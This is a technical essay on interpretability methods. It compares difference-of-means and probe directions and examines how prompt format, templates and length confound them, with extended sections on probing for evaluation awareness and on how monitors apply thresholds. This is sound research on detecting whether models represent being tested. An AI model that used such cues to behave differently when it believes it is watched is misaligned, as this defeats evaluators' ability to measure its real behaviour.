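Fel and colleagues use "pattern" for the direction in which the activation moves and "filter" for the direction that is best for reading the concept. Under their independence condition, the difference of means estimates the pattern and a least-squares probe estimates the filter. The pattern and the filter are the same direction only in special cases, such as when activations vary equally in every direction.

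*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) made a similar argument about the direction for true statements. If another feature varies independently of truth and its direction is not perpendicular to truth's, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from truth's, which avoids interference from the other feature. The paper instead proposed "mass-mean probing", which uses the difference of means and applies the covariance correction only when classifying data similar to the data used to estimate the covariance. It reports that mass-mean probing classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression and found directions that affected the model's output more strongly.

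The gap between a probe's weights and its pattern can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models, each trained to distinguish "recovering" from "failed" states. Multiplying a probe's weights (the filter) by the covariance of the activations gives its pattern, which had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of means in both models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the weights varied more with the questions used for training.

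Applying the correction also involves a choice. An activation has thousands of entries, and a study often has fewer prompts than that, in which case $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, handle this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to each variance:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives back the plain difference of means, and a smaller one applies more of the correction. The same value can have very different effects in different models because the average variance per dimension differs so much. It was about 0.01 in the paper's Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in its Gemma model. The paper therefore expresses $\lambda$ as a multiple of that average.

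For each direction in this family, they measured how well it detected truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and how strongly it changed the output when added to the activations. They held the disturbance to predictions on neutral text constant, so that a direction could not score higher by disrupting the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that best changed the output was closer to the difference of means than the direction that best detected the concept was. This supports the distinction between patterns and filters, but it does not show that the difference of means contains only the concept, because a companion feature that the model uses could also contribute to the effect.

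### When a probe can discount a companion feature

A probe can learn to ignore the layout only if doing so improves its fit to the data. The table extends the invented example to a case where concept and layout vary independently within each set and both coordinates include noise with variance 0.01.

| Concept in $A$ / $B$ | Layout in $A$ / $B$ | Cosine of mean difference with concept | Cosine of corrected difference with concept |
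|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% / 0% | 90% / 10% | 0.38 | above 0.99 |
| 80% / 20% | 90% / 10% | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both methods work when the layout is balanced. If the layout is unbalanced but the concept matches the labels exactly, the 10% of exceptions in each set are enough for the correction to discount the layout as unreliable. Those exceptions help the difference of means only by slightly reducing the layout's average imbalance.

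If the concept is present in only 80% of $A$ and 20% of $B$, the correction does not fully solve the problem, because the probe predicts which set a prompt came from and the layout predicts this well. A prompt with only the layout still scores about two and a half times as high as one with only the concept. Labelling each prompt by whether it contains the concept, rather than by its set, would fix this.

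There is no remedy if the two features are perfectly correlated, so that every prompt in $A$ has both and no prompt in $B$ has either. Weights on the concept, the layout or any mixture of the two can then separate the sets. According to Sadeghi and Becker, when the sets are separable and there are fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe approaches the direction with the widest margin between the sets as its penalty on large weights approaches zero. In this example, that direction is (1, 3), the same as the difference of means. High accuracy on new prompts with the same correlation would not show which feature the probe uses.

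A useful check is to measure how well the companion features alone predict the label. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which concerns conflicting instructions, trained a classifier on each prompt's type of constraint, the two styles involved and the direction of the conflict, without using activations. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, where chance would be 0.50. The best covariance-corrected direction reached 0.97. The study therefore attributes an improvement of 17 percentage points to the activations, rather than the full 47 points above chance.

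The choice of method depends on the purpose. Fel and colleagues wanted to stop an image classifier from relying on the background, after training it on photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. They penalised its dependence on the background direction, estimated in various ways, and measured its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Accuracy was only about 61% to 63% with the Fisher direction. It rose as the estimate moved away from that direction, then levelled off over a range that included the difference of means. They attribute this to the Fisher direction relying on coordinates that vary little, which left the classifier able to use the background through the others.

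### Six framings and one dominant component

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide a test case in which the two methods appear to disagree. They study six properties that they call functional metacognitive states: evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, audience expertise and intentionality. For each state, they put the same 200 questions after each of two prefixes. For evaluation awareness, one prefix says that the answer "will be scored for correctness" and the other says that a friend is asking casually. For perceived risk, one describes the task as safety-critical and the other as a practice problem with no stakes.

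They record the activation at the last token of the prompt, train a logistic probe at every layer, and keep the most accurate probe for each property. They also apply principal component analysis to the six raw differences of means to find the direction along which these vectors vary most and the share of their total variance that lies along it.

| Model | Average accuracy of best probes | Variance on first component | Largest cosine between probes, ignoring sign |
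|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 | 91.6% | below 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 96.9% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.00 | 72.0% | below 0.05 (three properties) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.00 | 96.1% | 0.15 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.74 | 68.0% | 0.16 |

The raw differences seem to lie mostly along one direction, while the probes are nearly perpendicular. Li and colleagues attribute that direction to a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified", and conclude that the probes isolate six separate states that this signal obscures.

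The design makes that reading of the shared signal unlikely. Both prompts in every pair have a prefix, so a feature that only marked the presence of a prefix would have the same average strength on each side and would cancel out. To remain in the difference, the signal would have to be consistently stronger for one framing than for the other across the six properties.

The difference between the two means could reflect formality. The positive prefixes mention scoring, a mathematical expert, safety, a PhD researcher and precise facts, while the negative ones mention a friend, a practice problem, a five-year-old and creative exploration. This is a conjecture from the wording. A difference in formality would not cancel when the means are subtracted, unlike the presence of a prefix, which both sets share. Word count is a less promising explanation, because the example prefixes differ by at most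 two words within a pair.

The percentages could arise without any shared signal. If six differences were perpendicular, one of length 10 and five of length 1, the long one would account for about 95% of the total squared length. The first component would lie close to it, even though the six have nothing in common. The dominant component in the models could likewise reflect one framing that changes the activations much more than the others do.

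Principal component analysis also usually subtracts the average of the vectors first, which would remove any component that was equally strong in all six differences. This subtraction leaves at most five independent directions, and Li and colleagues report 0.0% for the sixth component in all four models for which they list it. That is consistent with the average having been subtracted, though a very small share would also round to zero.

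The perpendicular probes are weak evidence of separate states, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 in absolute value. Li and colleagues' probes are also nearly perpendicular when they have learned nothing. In Llama-4-Scout, the audience probe's best accuracy was 0.43, below chance, and its cosine with each of the other five probes was 0.00. In Qwen3-0.6B, the intentionality probe was exactly at chance, and its cosines were also close to zero.

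Li and colleagues compare the best probe for each property, even if the probes come from different layers. In Qwen3-14B, the best probes for most properties came from layers 4 to 6, but the one for audience expertise came from a later layer. A model can represent the same feature along different directions at different layers, so a low cosine between probes from different layers need not mean that the features differ.

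Nearly perpendicular filters can also come from similar patterns. For example, the differences of means (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9. If activations have a variance of 90 along the first coordinate and 1 along the other two, the covariance-corrected directions are about (0.03, 1, 0) and (0.03, 0, 1), and their cosine is only 0.001. These numbers are compatible with Li and colleagues' interpretation that the correction suppresses a large shared component and leaves a specific one for each property. But the specific components might come from particular words in the prefixes, and the cosine would be just as low.

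The probes had little chance to distinguish a state from its wording. Li and colleagues use fixed prefixes, so their 200 pairs vary the question much more than the framing. If all prompts labelled "evaluation" contain the same sentence about scoring, the data match the last row of the previous table, where the concept and its companion are perfectly correlated. Each probe is also trained only on the two framings of its own property, so its training data cannot show what the six contrasts have in common.

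Li and colleagues address a related objection by testing the probes on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from outside the training material. Average accuracy was 0.94 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 for Qwen3-30B. Those probes are therefore unlikely to depend on mathematical content, but the test reuses the same framing templates, so a probe that recognised the wording of a prefix could transfer just as well.

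Some of the accuracies are also less certain than they look. Li and colleagues describe 400 examples per property with a fifth held out, which would make 80 test examples. But for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout, every layer-wise accuracy they report is a multiple of one seventh, as it would be with seven test examples. Llama-4-Scout's score of 0.71 for evaluation awareness would then be five out of seven. Guessing would do at least that well about 23% of the time at a single layer, and more often when the best of many layers is chosen.

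They also steer the models by adding each probe's weights to the activations. The clearest result is for computational effort in Qwen3-30B, whose answers averaged 491 words when it was pushed towards brevity and 680 when it was pushed the other way. Accuracy was also higher with the push towards brevity, at 88% compared with 81%, but this is a difference of one question out of 16. Pushing towards evaluation awareness made the answers of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B less formal, the opposite of what Li and colleagues had predicted. They interpret this as a mismatch between the direction and their measure of behaviour, but it could also mean that the probe was detecting something other than evaluation awareness.

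A third condition with no prefix would test the "modified prompt" explanation. If adding a prefix is enough to produce a strong common signal, both framings should shift the mean activation away from the mean for the unframed questions in roughly the same direction. Comparing the lengths and cosines of the six raw differences at a single layer would show whether they share a component or one of them is much longer. Separating each state from its wording would require several paraphrases of each framing, with some held out from training.

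## How much of the direction comes from prompt format?

Benchmark questions usually have lettered options, a fixed layout and a place for the answer, while people who want help write freely. A direction computed from benchmark questions and chat messages could therefore reflect the layout, the purpose of the prompt, or both. Devbunova (2026) tried to separate layout from purpose in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

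### Chats that look like tests

Devbunova's design crosses two properties. The context is evaluation if the prompt exists to test a model and deployment if a user wants help. The format is either a benchmark layout, such as a multiple-choice question, or casual free text. This gives four groups of prompts:

- **Benchmark evaluation:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
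- **Casual deployment:** opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots.
- **Benchmark deployment:** ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- **Casual evaluation:** opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

Devbunova recorded the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained two logistic probes at each of several layers. The first was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark evaluation and casual deployment, with prompt lengths matched. The second was trained on all four groups, with a fifth of the prompts held out for testing. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

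| Training data | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast sorted the prompts almost entirely by format, and probes at other layers gave nearly the same percentages. When DeepSeek rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic style but left them as free text, the probe classified about 0% as evaluation, so tone alone did not produce this result. Small details of the layout also affected the results. DeepSeek had filled in an answer in some multiple-choice rewrites, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewrites as evaluation.

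Devbunova tested probes rather than differences of means, but the confound affects both because it is in the data. In the usual contrast, every evaluation prompt has a benchmark layout and no deployment prompt does, so neither method can separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the prompt being an evaluation.

The success of the probe trained on all four groups is harder to interpret. Devbunova describes the casual evaluation set as a proxy. MuTual tests a model by asking about a whole dialogue, and an opening line alone gives little sign of a test. The first probe's 0% on these lines may therefore be reasonable, and the second probe's 100% may mean that it learned to recognise MuTual's style. It could also have learned DeepSeek's style from the rewritten prompts. The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the probe's accuracy on them cannot rule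 this out.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections built to test whether models comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation, so the second probe had not learned to detect evaluation in general.

It is also debatable whether the first probe's 94.5% was an error. Devbunova defines context by where a prompt came from, but the model receives only the text. A user's question with four lettered options added looks like a test question, and a model could reasonably treat it as one. The result shows that layout determined the classification, but not that the model lacks a representation of being tested.

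### Differences of means on the same prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts and did test differences of means. For ten of Google's Gemma models, they computed a direction at each layer from separate pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts, then projected Devbunova's prompts onto it. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen deployment prompt (0.5 is chance).

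The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, but between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers. In three of the models this average was below 0.5, so at some layers the direction must have ranked the prompts the wrong way round. The best-layer figures also overstate how well those layers would do on other prompts, because each layer was chosen for having the highest score on these ones.

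Prompt format alone can produce an AUROC moderately above 0.5. A detector that responds only to benchmark layout scores 0.5 if that layout is equally common in evaluation and deployment prompts, but 0.58 if half the evaluation prompts and a third of the deployment prompts have it. Nayan and colleagues note that the classes in this dataset are unbalanced. Calculating the AUROC separately within each format would avoid the problem.

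They also asked the models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on chat transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, and the best score on those prompts across 32 model runs was 0.622. Some models that did well on transcripts correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format. The models' answers therefore depended on layout much as Devbunova's first probe did.

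Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the internal representation persists when the format changes. They trained a logistic probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them evaluation-like and half deployment-like. They then added text to held-out questions, such as a request to answer in a structured data format or a statement that the AI is undergoing testing. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even as the model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338.

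This shows that the probe still works when text is added, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't depend on format. Both evaluation and deployment questions received the additions. If an addition shifts every activation by roughly the same amount, the ranking of the prompts stays the same, whatever feature produced it. A probe that detected a telltale phrase in the original questions would therefore also pass this test. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same questions, so the logistic probe's result does not apply to a direction computed from means.

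### Instructions, examples and answer tokens

Researchers who avoid mixing benchmark questions with chats still have to choose a template. They can begin with an instruction, include worked examples, or append an answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven combinations of these choices on Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts came from 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For every dataset and combination, Braun computed the difference in mean activations from 250 pairs of prompts.

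The directions for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. One reason for the low values is that Braun recorded the activations at different positions. If the prompt included an answer, Braun used the answer token. Otherwise, Braun used the last token before the model began to answer, where the model is performing a different task. Position doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the three combinations without an appended answer were recorded at the same position and their cosines were still only 0.32 to 0.44.

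Despite these differences, the directions had similar average effects when Braun added them to the model's activations. On average, every combination's direction raised the score of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to the alternative, and none was clearly best. Datasets that responded well to one combination's direction usually responded well to the others'. On individual questions, the agreement between the directions' effects was much weaker and sometimes negative. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of questions.

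Adding either of two nearly perpendicular directions to a model's activations can have the same average effect, because each direction only needs a component that changes the answer. Suppose the first coordinate controls the behaviour and the other two represent the wording of two templates. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, yet adding either one increases the behaviour's coordinate by 1. A new prompt written in the first template would have a high projection onto the first direction even if the behaviour were absent. Similar steering effects therefore do not show that two directions would give similar measurements.

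Braun also found that steering worked better on datasets whose individual differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. If all the differences have the same length, this average equals the length of the mean divided by the length of an individual difference, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Individual differences were typically about twice as long as their mean for the most steerable datasets (an average cosine of about 0.5) and more than four times as long for the least steerable (less than 0.25).

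But directions can agree because their prompts share a template. When Braun put an instruction in each prompt to encourage or discourage the behaviour and did not append an answer, the direction from ten pairs was already very close to the direction from the full dataset. This is probably because every pair contrasted the same two instructions, so the effect of their wording recurred in every activation difference. These directions steered no better than those from other prompt formats. Comparing agreement between behaviours under one template may be informative, but higher agreement under a new template is not evidence of a better direction.

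Conversely, a format feature that is balanced across the prompts can lower the agreement between individual differences without biasing their mean. When the activation comes from the answer token, it depends on whether that token is "A" or "B". If "A" shows the behaviour in 60% of the questions, the difference of means includes 0.2 times the difference between the two tokens' activations. Making each letter show the behaviour in half the questions removes this contribution from the mean, but not from the individual differences. Suppose the behaviour contributes 1 to each difference and the letter contributes plus or minus 3 in a perpendicular direction. With the letters balanced, the mean points exactly in the behaviour's direction, but its cosine with each individual difference is only 0.32.

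Braun attributes low agreement to behaviours that a single direction represents poorly, but in this example one direction represents the behaviour perfectly. Calculating agreement separately for questions where "A" shows the behaviour and questions where "B" does would distinguish the two explanations. Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 study Braun builds on, had already found that on some datasets steering depended on which letter or word expressed the behaviour, and that some directions worked poorly after changes to the prompt.

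### The same relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared directions across larger changes of format. They presented seven relations between words, such as "opposite of" and "plural of", as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In each prompt, they gave a few examples of the relation and then asked the model to apply it to a new case.

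They studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, in four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They built two kinds of vector, each by summing the outputs of a few heads. For a *function vector*, they chose the heads with the most influence on the answer. They measured a head's influence by scrambling the examples in a prompt, inserting the head's average output from intact prompts, and checking how much this restored the right answer. For a *concept vector*, they chose the heads whose outputs were most similar across prompts with the same relation, regardless of format.

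The direction of the function vectors depended mostly on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation in open and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. Opiełka and colleagues did not subtract a control set, so a shared offset may account for part of the 0.90. An offset common to both formats would raise the cosines between them, so it cannot explain why those cosines were low. Concept vectors depended less on format, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type.

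Opiełka and colleagues used steering to show what the function vectors contained. In one test, they averaged the selected heads' outputs over 50 "opposite" prompts, all in one format, to get a vector. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B a different prompt, which mixed examples of English opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". They added the vector to the model's activations and recorded which next tokens became more likely.

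| Format used to build the vector | Function vector: largest increases | Concept vector: largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open question, French | "su", 31 points; "dou", 27 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The French fragments are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The multiple-choice prompts ended with an opening bracket before the answer's letter, and their function vector promoted that bracket. A researcher who knew only that the vector came from prompts about opposites would have expected it to promote something else.

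The concept vectors show that some of the information these models hold about a relation changes little between formats. But Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for their consistency across these same three formats, so the heads may be less consistent in a fourth. The concept vectors also had smaller effects than function vectors when formats matched, and almost none when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. An ordinary mean activation from the residual stream includes the outputs of both kinds of head, and averaging does not give more weight to the less format-dependent ones.

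### When wording matters less

Wording is not always the main source of disagreement. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied three models using 20 concepts, including apathy and a habit of treating every topic as cookery. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging the concept and the other not. Combining every pair with the same 100 questions gave 500 activation differences per concept at each layer.

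This design separates two kinds of disagreement. If different instruction pairs give different directions for the same question, the wording matters. If they agree on each question but the direction changes from one question to another, the subject matter is responsible. Robertson and colleagues summarise the second pattern with a ratio they call granularity:

$$G=\frac{\text{average cosine between differences for the same question}}{\text{average cosine between all differences}}$$

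A value near 1 means that differences are about as consistent across questions as within one. Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach a lower best steering score (correlation −0.46). Robertson and colleagues conclude that changes of direction between questions are the more persistent problem, because better instructions or a different averaging method does little to reduce them. They also report that removing disagreement between instructions can substantially improve steering for some concepts, so wording had some effect even in this design.

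However, several features of the design keep the variation due to wording small. One language model wrote all five instruction pairs from a single definition of the concept, so they probably resemble one another more than instructions by five independent researchers would. Every pair was used with the same questions, so differences in topic could not be mistaken for differences in wording. No pair changed the basic format, for example from open to multiple-choice questions. Because the findings cover only similar instructions, they cannot show how far a new format would rotate the direction.

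The number of templates also matters. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance that comes from the choice of template, $\kappa^2$ the variance from the choice of question, and $\sigma^2$ whatever remains. If a study uses $T$ templates with the same $Q$ questions, the expected squared error in the average difference is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{T}+\frac{\kappa^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma^2}{TQ}$$

Suppose the true difference has length 1, and the variances are 1 for templates, 10 for questions and 50 for the remainder. With five templates and 100 questions, the three terms are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Templates contribute twice as much error as questions, even though questions have ten times the variance, because the average includes only five templates. The estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.85 with the true one.

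With a single template and 500 questions, the number of differences is the same, but the cosine falls to about 0.69. Repeating that study with new questions and the same template would not reveal the problem, because the two estimates would have a cosine of about 0.94 with each other. *Granularity* addresses the separate concern that, if the direction really changes from question to question, an accurate average may still fit few individual questions well.

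In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a direction by editing text. One model described an activation in words, Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of the description with a fixed passage, and another model converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The direction was the average difference between the two resulting activations over 35 points in one piece of mathematical reasoning. Directions from more points or more pieces of reasoning had cosines of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another. These cosines measure stability across the reasoning, but they don't measure how much the direction depends on the passage's wording.

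Reweighting the templates is also an insensitive check. Suppose five templates give differences of equal length, and any two of these differences have a cosine of 0.9. Changing from equal weights to 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives a direction whose cosine with the original is 0.99. If the cosine between any two differences is only 0.2, that figure is still 0.89. A direction that changes little under reweighting may therefore come from templates that have little in common, so it is better to report the cosines between the templates' separate directions.

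### Averaging within each format

Devbunova's four groups suggest a way to remove format from a difference of means. Suppose evaluation has strength 1 in a model's activations, benchmark format has strength 3 in a perpendicular direction, and the two effects simply add. Leaving out the shared offset, the group means are:

| | Evaluation | Deployment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
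| Casual | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The usual contrast subtracts casual deployment from benchmark evaluation, which gives (1, 3). This has a cosine of only 0.32 with the effect of evaluation. The alternative is to subtract deployment from evaluation within each format and then average the two results:

$$d=\tfrac12\big[(\mu_{EB}-\mu_{DB})+(\mu_{EC}-\mu_{DC})\big]$$

Here $E$ and $D$ stand for evaluation and deployment, and $B$ and $C$ for benchmark and casual. The result is (1, 0), and format contributes nothing to it.

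When the groups have different sizes, the result depends on whether we pool the formats before or after subtracting. Suppose 80% of the evaluation prompts but only 20% of the deployment prompts have a benchmark layout. Pooling all prompts by context before subtracting gives (1, 1.8), because the result still includes the imbalance in format. Subtracting within each format first still gives (1, 0).

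The example also shows why Devbunova's percentages need care. Along the direction of (1, 3), the four groups have the following projections:

| Group | Projection |
|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | 3.16 |
| Benchmark deployment | 2.85 |
| Casual evaluation | 0.32 |
| Casual deployment | 0 |

A threshold halfway between the two groups in the usual contrast would be 1.58, and it would separate the prompts purely by format. Yet within each format, the evaluation prompts project 0.32 higher than the deployment prompts. A probe that classifies 94.5% of rewritten chats as evaluation could likewise contain some information about context that is lost when its scores are thresholded. Comparing the scores of prompts in the same format would show whether it does.

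Averaging the differences found within each format isolates the effect of evaluation only to the extent that the effects of context and format add. They don't simply add when they interact, meaning that a particular combination of context and format has an extra effect. Suppose benchmark evaluation prompts have an extra feature of strength 2 that the other groups lack, such as a phrase common in exam questions. With a third coordinate for this feature, the difference between evaluation and other prompts is (1, 0, 2) in the benchmark format and (1, 0, 0) in the casual format. Averaging halves the extra feature but doesn't remove it. The result is (1, 0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the effect of evaluation, (1, 0, 0).

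Nayan and colleagues report measurements that show such interactions. They applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, to Gemma-3-1B-Instruct and averaged two of the features over Devbunova's groups. The last two columns give the evaluation average minus the deployment average within each format.

| Feature | Benchmark evaluation | Benchmark deployment | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Difference within benchmark | Difference within casual |
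|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15800 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 10.6 | −1.0 |
| 547 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 44.6 | 13.8 | −1.1 | 30.8 |

Each feature has a large positive difference in one format and a small negative one in the other, so neither is good evidence of a general response to being tested. Averaging over the two formats hides this and makes both appear to respond to evaluation, with differences of 4.8 and 14.9. Nayan and colleagues link feature 15800 to words such as "statements", which suit the phrasing of benchmark questions. Feature 547's difference in the casual format may reflect the style of MuTual's dialogue.

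A researcher should therefore compute the difference within each format and compare the results before averaging them. In the invented example, (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.45, which suggests that the differences contain more than a common effect. A high cosine does not rule out a confound that both formats share, such as the phrase "AI evaluator" in every evaluation prompt, and averaging preserves such a confound in full.

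### Testing on a template left out of the average

A direction that represents the property should also separate prompts with the property from prompts without it in a template that was not used to compute the direction. With five templates, a researcher can compute the direction from four, project prompts in the fifth onto it, and repeat until each template has been left out once. Each template needs prompts with and without the property, because otherwise a change in the projection could come from the template alone.

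In the interaction example, evaluation and deployment prompts differ by (1, 0, 2) in the benchmark format. Along the direction of that difference, they are 2.24 apart there but only 0.45 apart in the casual format, so most of the apparent effect of evaluation was specific to the benchmark format. A direction computed from the casual prompts themselves would place the two casual contexts 1 apart. This comparison helps distinguish a direction that transfers poorly from a model that barely represents the property in the new format.

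A direction's ability to rank prompts and its ability to classify them with a fixed threshold need separate tests. A new template may add 5 to every projection, which leaves the ranking of its prompts unchanged but puts them all above a threshold set on the other templates. A researcher can still compare prompts with and without the property within that template, but an automatic monitor that applies the old threshold would flag every prompt. The results for individual templates also matter, because a direction can fail completely on one template and still have a good average.

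The test's difficulty depends on which prompts the researcher leaves out when building the direction. Leaving out close paraphrases of the same instruction tests sensitivity to wording. A harder test is to build the direction from open questions and check it on multiple-choice ones, which tests sensitivity to format. Opiełka and colleagues ran a steering experiment of this harder kind, applying vectors built from French or multiple-choice prompts to open questions in English.

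## How does length enter the average?

Length is harder to balance than layout because it takes many values and often varies with the property under study. When a user seeks praise for a poem or essay, the prompt usually includes the text, so it tends to be longer than a neutral request. Prompt length and response length also have different effects, which depend on whether the researcher averages over tokens or records only the last one.

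### The first token and the template

Researchers still represent a prompt by averaging activations over all its tokens, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). Each of the prompt's $T$ tokens has weight $1/T$, so a token that appears once in every prompt counts for less in a longer one.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 500 at the first token and 1 at every other token. Its average over the prompt is

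$$\frac{500+(T-1)}{T}=1+\frac{499}{T}$$

The coordinate's average is 50.9 for a prompt of 10 tokens and 10.98 for a prompt of 50. Length alone produces this gap of almost 40, because the coordinate is 500 at the first token of both prompts and 1 at every other token. If one prompt set contains the short prompts and the other the long ones, this coordinate may dominate the difference of means. Leaving out the first token gives an average of 1 for both prompts.

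Real models have first tokens like this. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports measurements of the activation at the special token that Llama and Mistral models add to the start of a text. In Llama-3.2-3B, this activation had a length of about 593 through the middle layers, roughly 14 times that of a typical activation later in the text. The activation was identical for all eight prompts tested, because the first token can attend only to itself. It contributes a vector of length about 59 to a 10-token average and about 12 to a 50-token average. The difference of about 47 is larger than the length of a typical activation, which is about 42.

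The first token's contribution cancels between the two sets only if the average of $1/T$, where $T$ is the prompt length in tokens, is the same in both. Equal average lengths do not guarantee this. In the invented example, if every prompt in set $A$ has 30 tokens, while half the prompts in set $B$ have 10 and half have 50, both sets average 30 tokens, but the coordinate averages 17.6 in $A$ and 30.9 in $B$.

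A researcher should also check where the large activation is. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8, the unusually high attention it receives moved with it. Qwen models do not add a start token, so their first activation depends on whatever token comes first, although a chat template usually makes that token the same for every prompt.

Template tokens have the same effect on a smaller scale. A 20-token template makes up half of a 40-token prompt but a tenth of a 200-token one. Omitting the first token barely changes this difference. Averaging only over the user's words removes the template tokens from the average, although the template can still influence the activations at the words that follow it.

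Some studies skip more than the first token. According to the summary *anthropic emotions 2026*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, averaged activations over short stories from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. This also excludes the start of the text.

An average can reveal length even without an unusual token. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged the word vectors in Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to sort the averages into eight bands of sentence length. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered accuracy only slightly. Their explanation is that values centred roughly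 on zero cancel out as more words are averaged, so longer sentences have shorter average vectors.

When a language model's activations share a large offset, averaging over a prompt's tokens cancels only the part that varies between tokens. This need not bias an ordinary difference of means, but it can if the researcher first scales each prompt's average to unit norm. Suppose the offset has norm 10 and each token adds an independent, perpendicular remainder of norm 30. The average remainder has a norm of about 10 over 9 tokens and about 1 over 900. After scaling, the component along the offset is 0.71 for the short prompt and nearly 1 for the long one, so a difference in prompt length produces a shift along the offset.

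### Position in the text

Most open models now use rotary position embeddings, which build the distance between two tokens, but not their absolute positions, into the attention score. Ruscio and colleagues tested whether absolute position affects the scores anyway. They predicted each attention head's scores from distance alone, then added the two tokens' absolute positions as predictors and measured how much more variance this explained.

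The improvement was 25 to 31 percentage points for the first five tokens in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It fell to about 3 points for tokens 13 to 25 and 0.3 points beyond token 200. Part of the effect comes from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask, between 20% and 51% of the effect at the first five tokens remained, which they attribute to the activations.

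An average over a short prompt therefore gives more weight to the positions where this effect is strongest. For a study that records only the last token, the difference between positions 100 and 150 probably matters much less. But these measurements are of attention scores and do not show how far a given change in position moves an activation along a reference direction.

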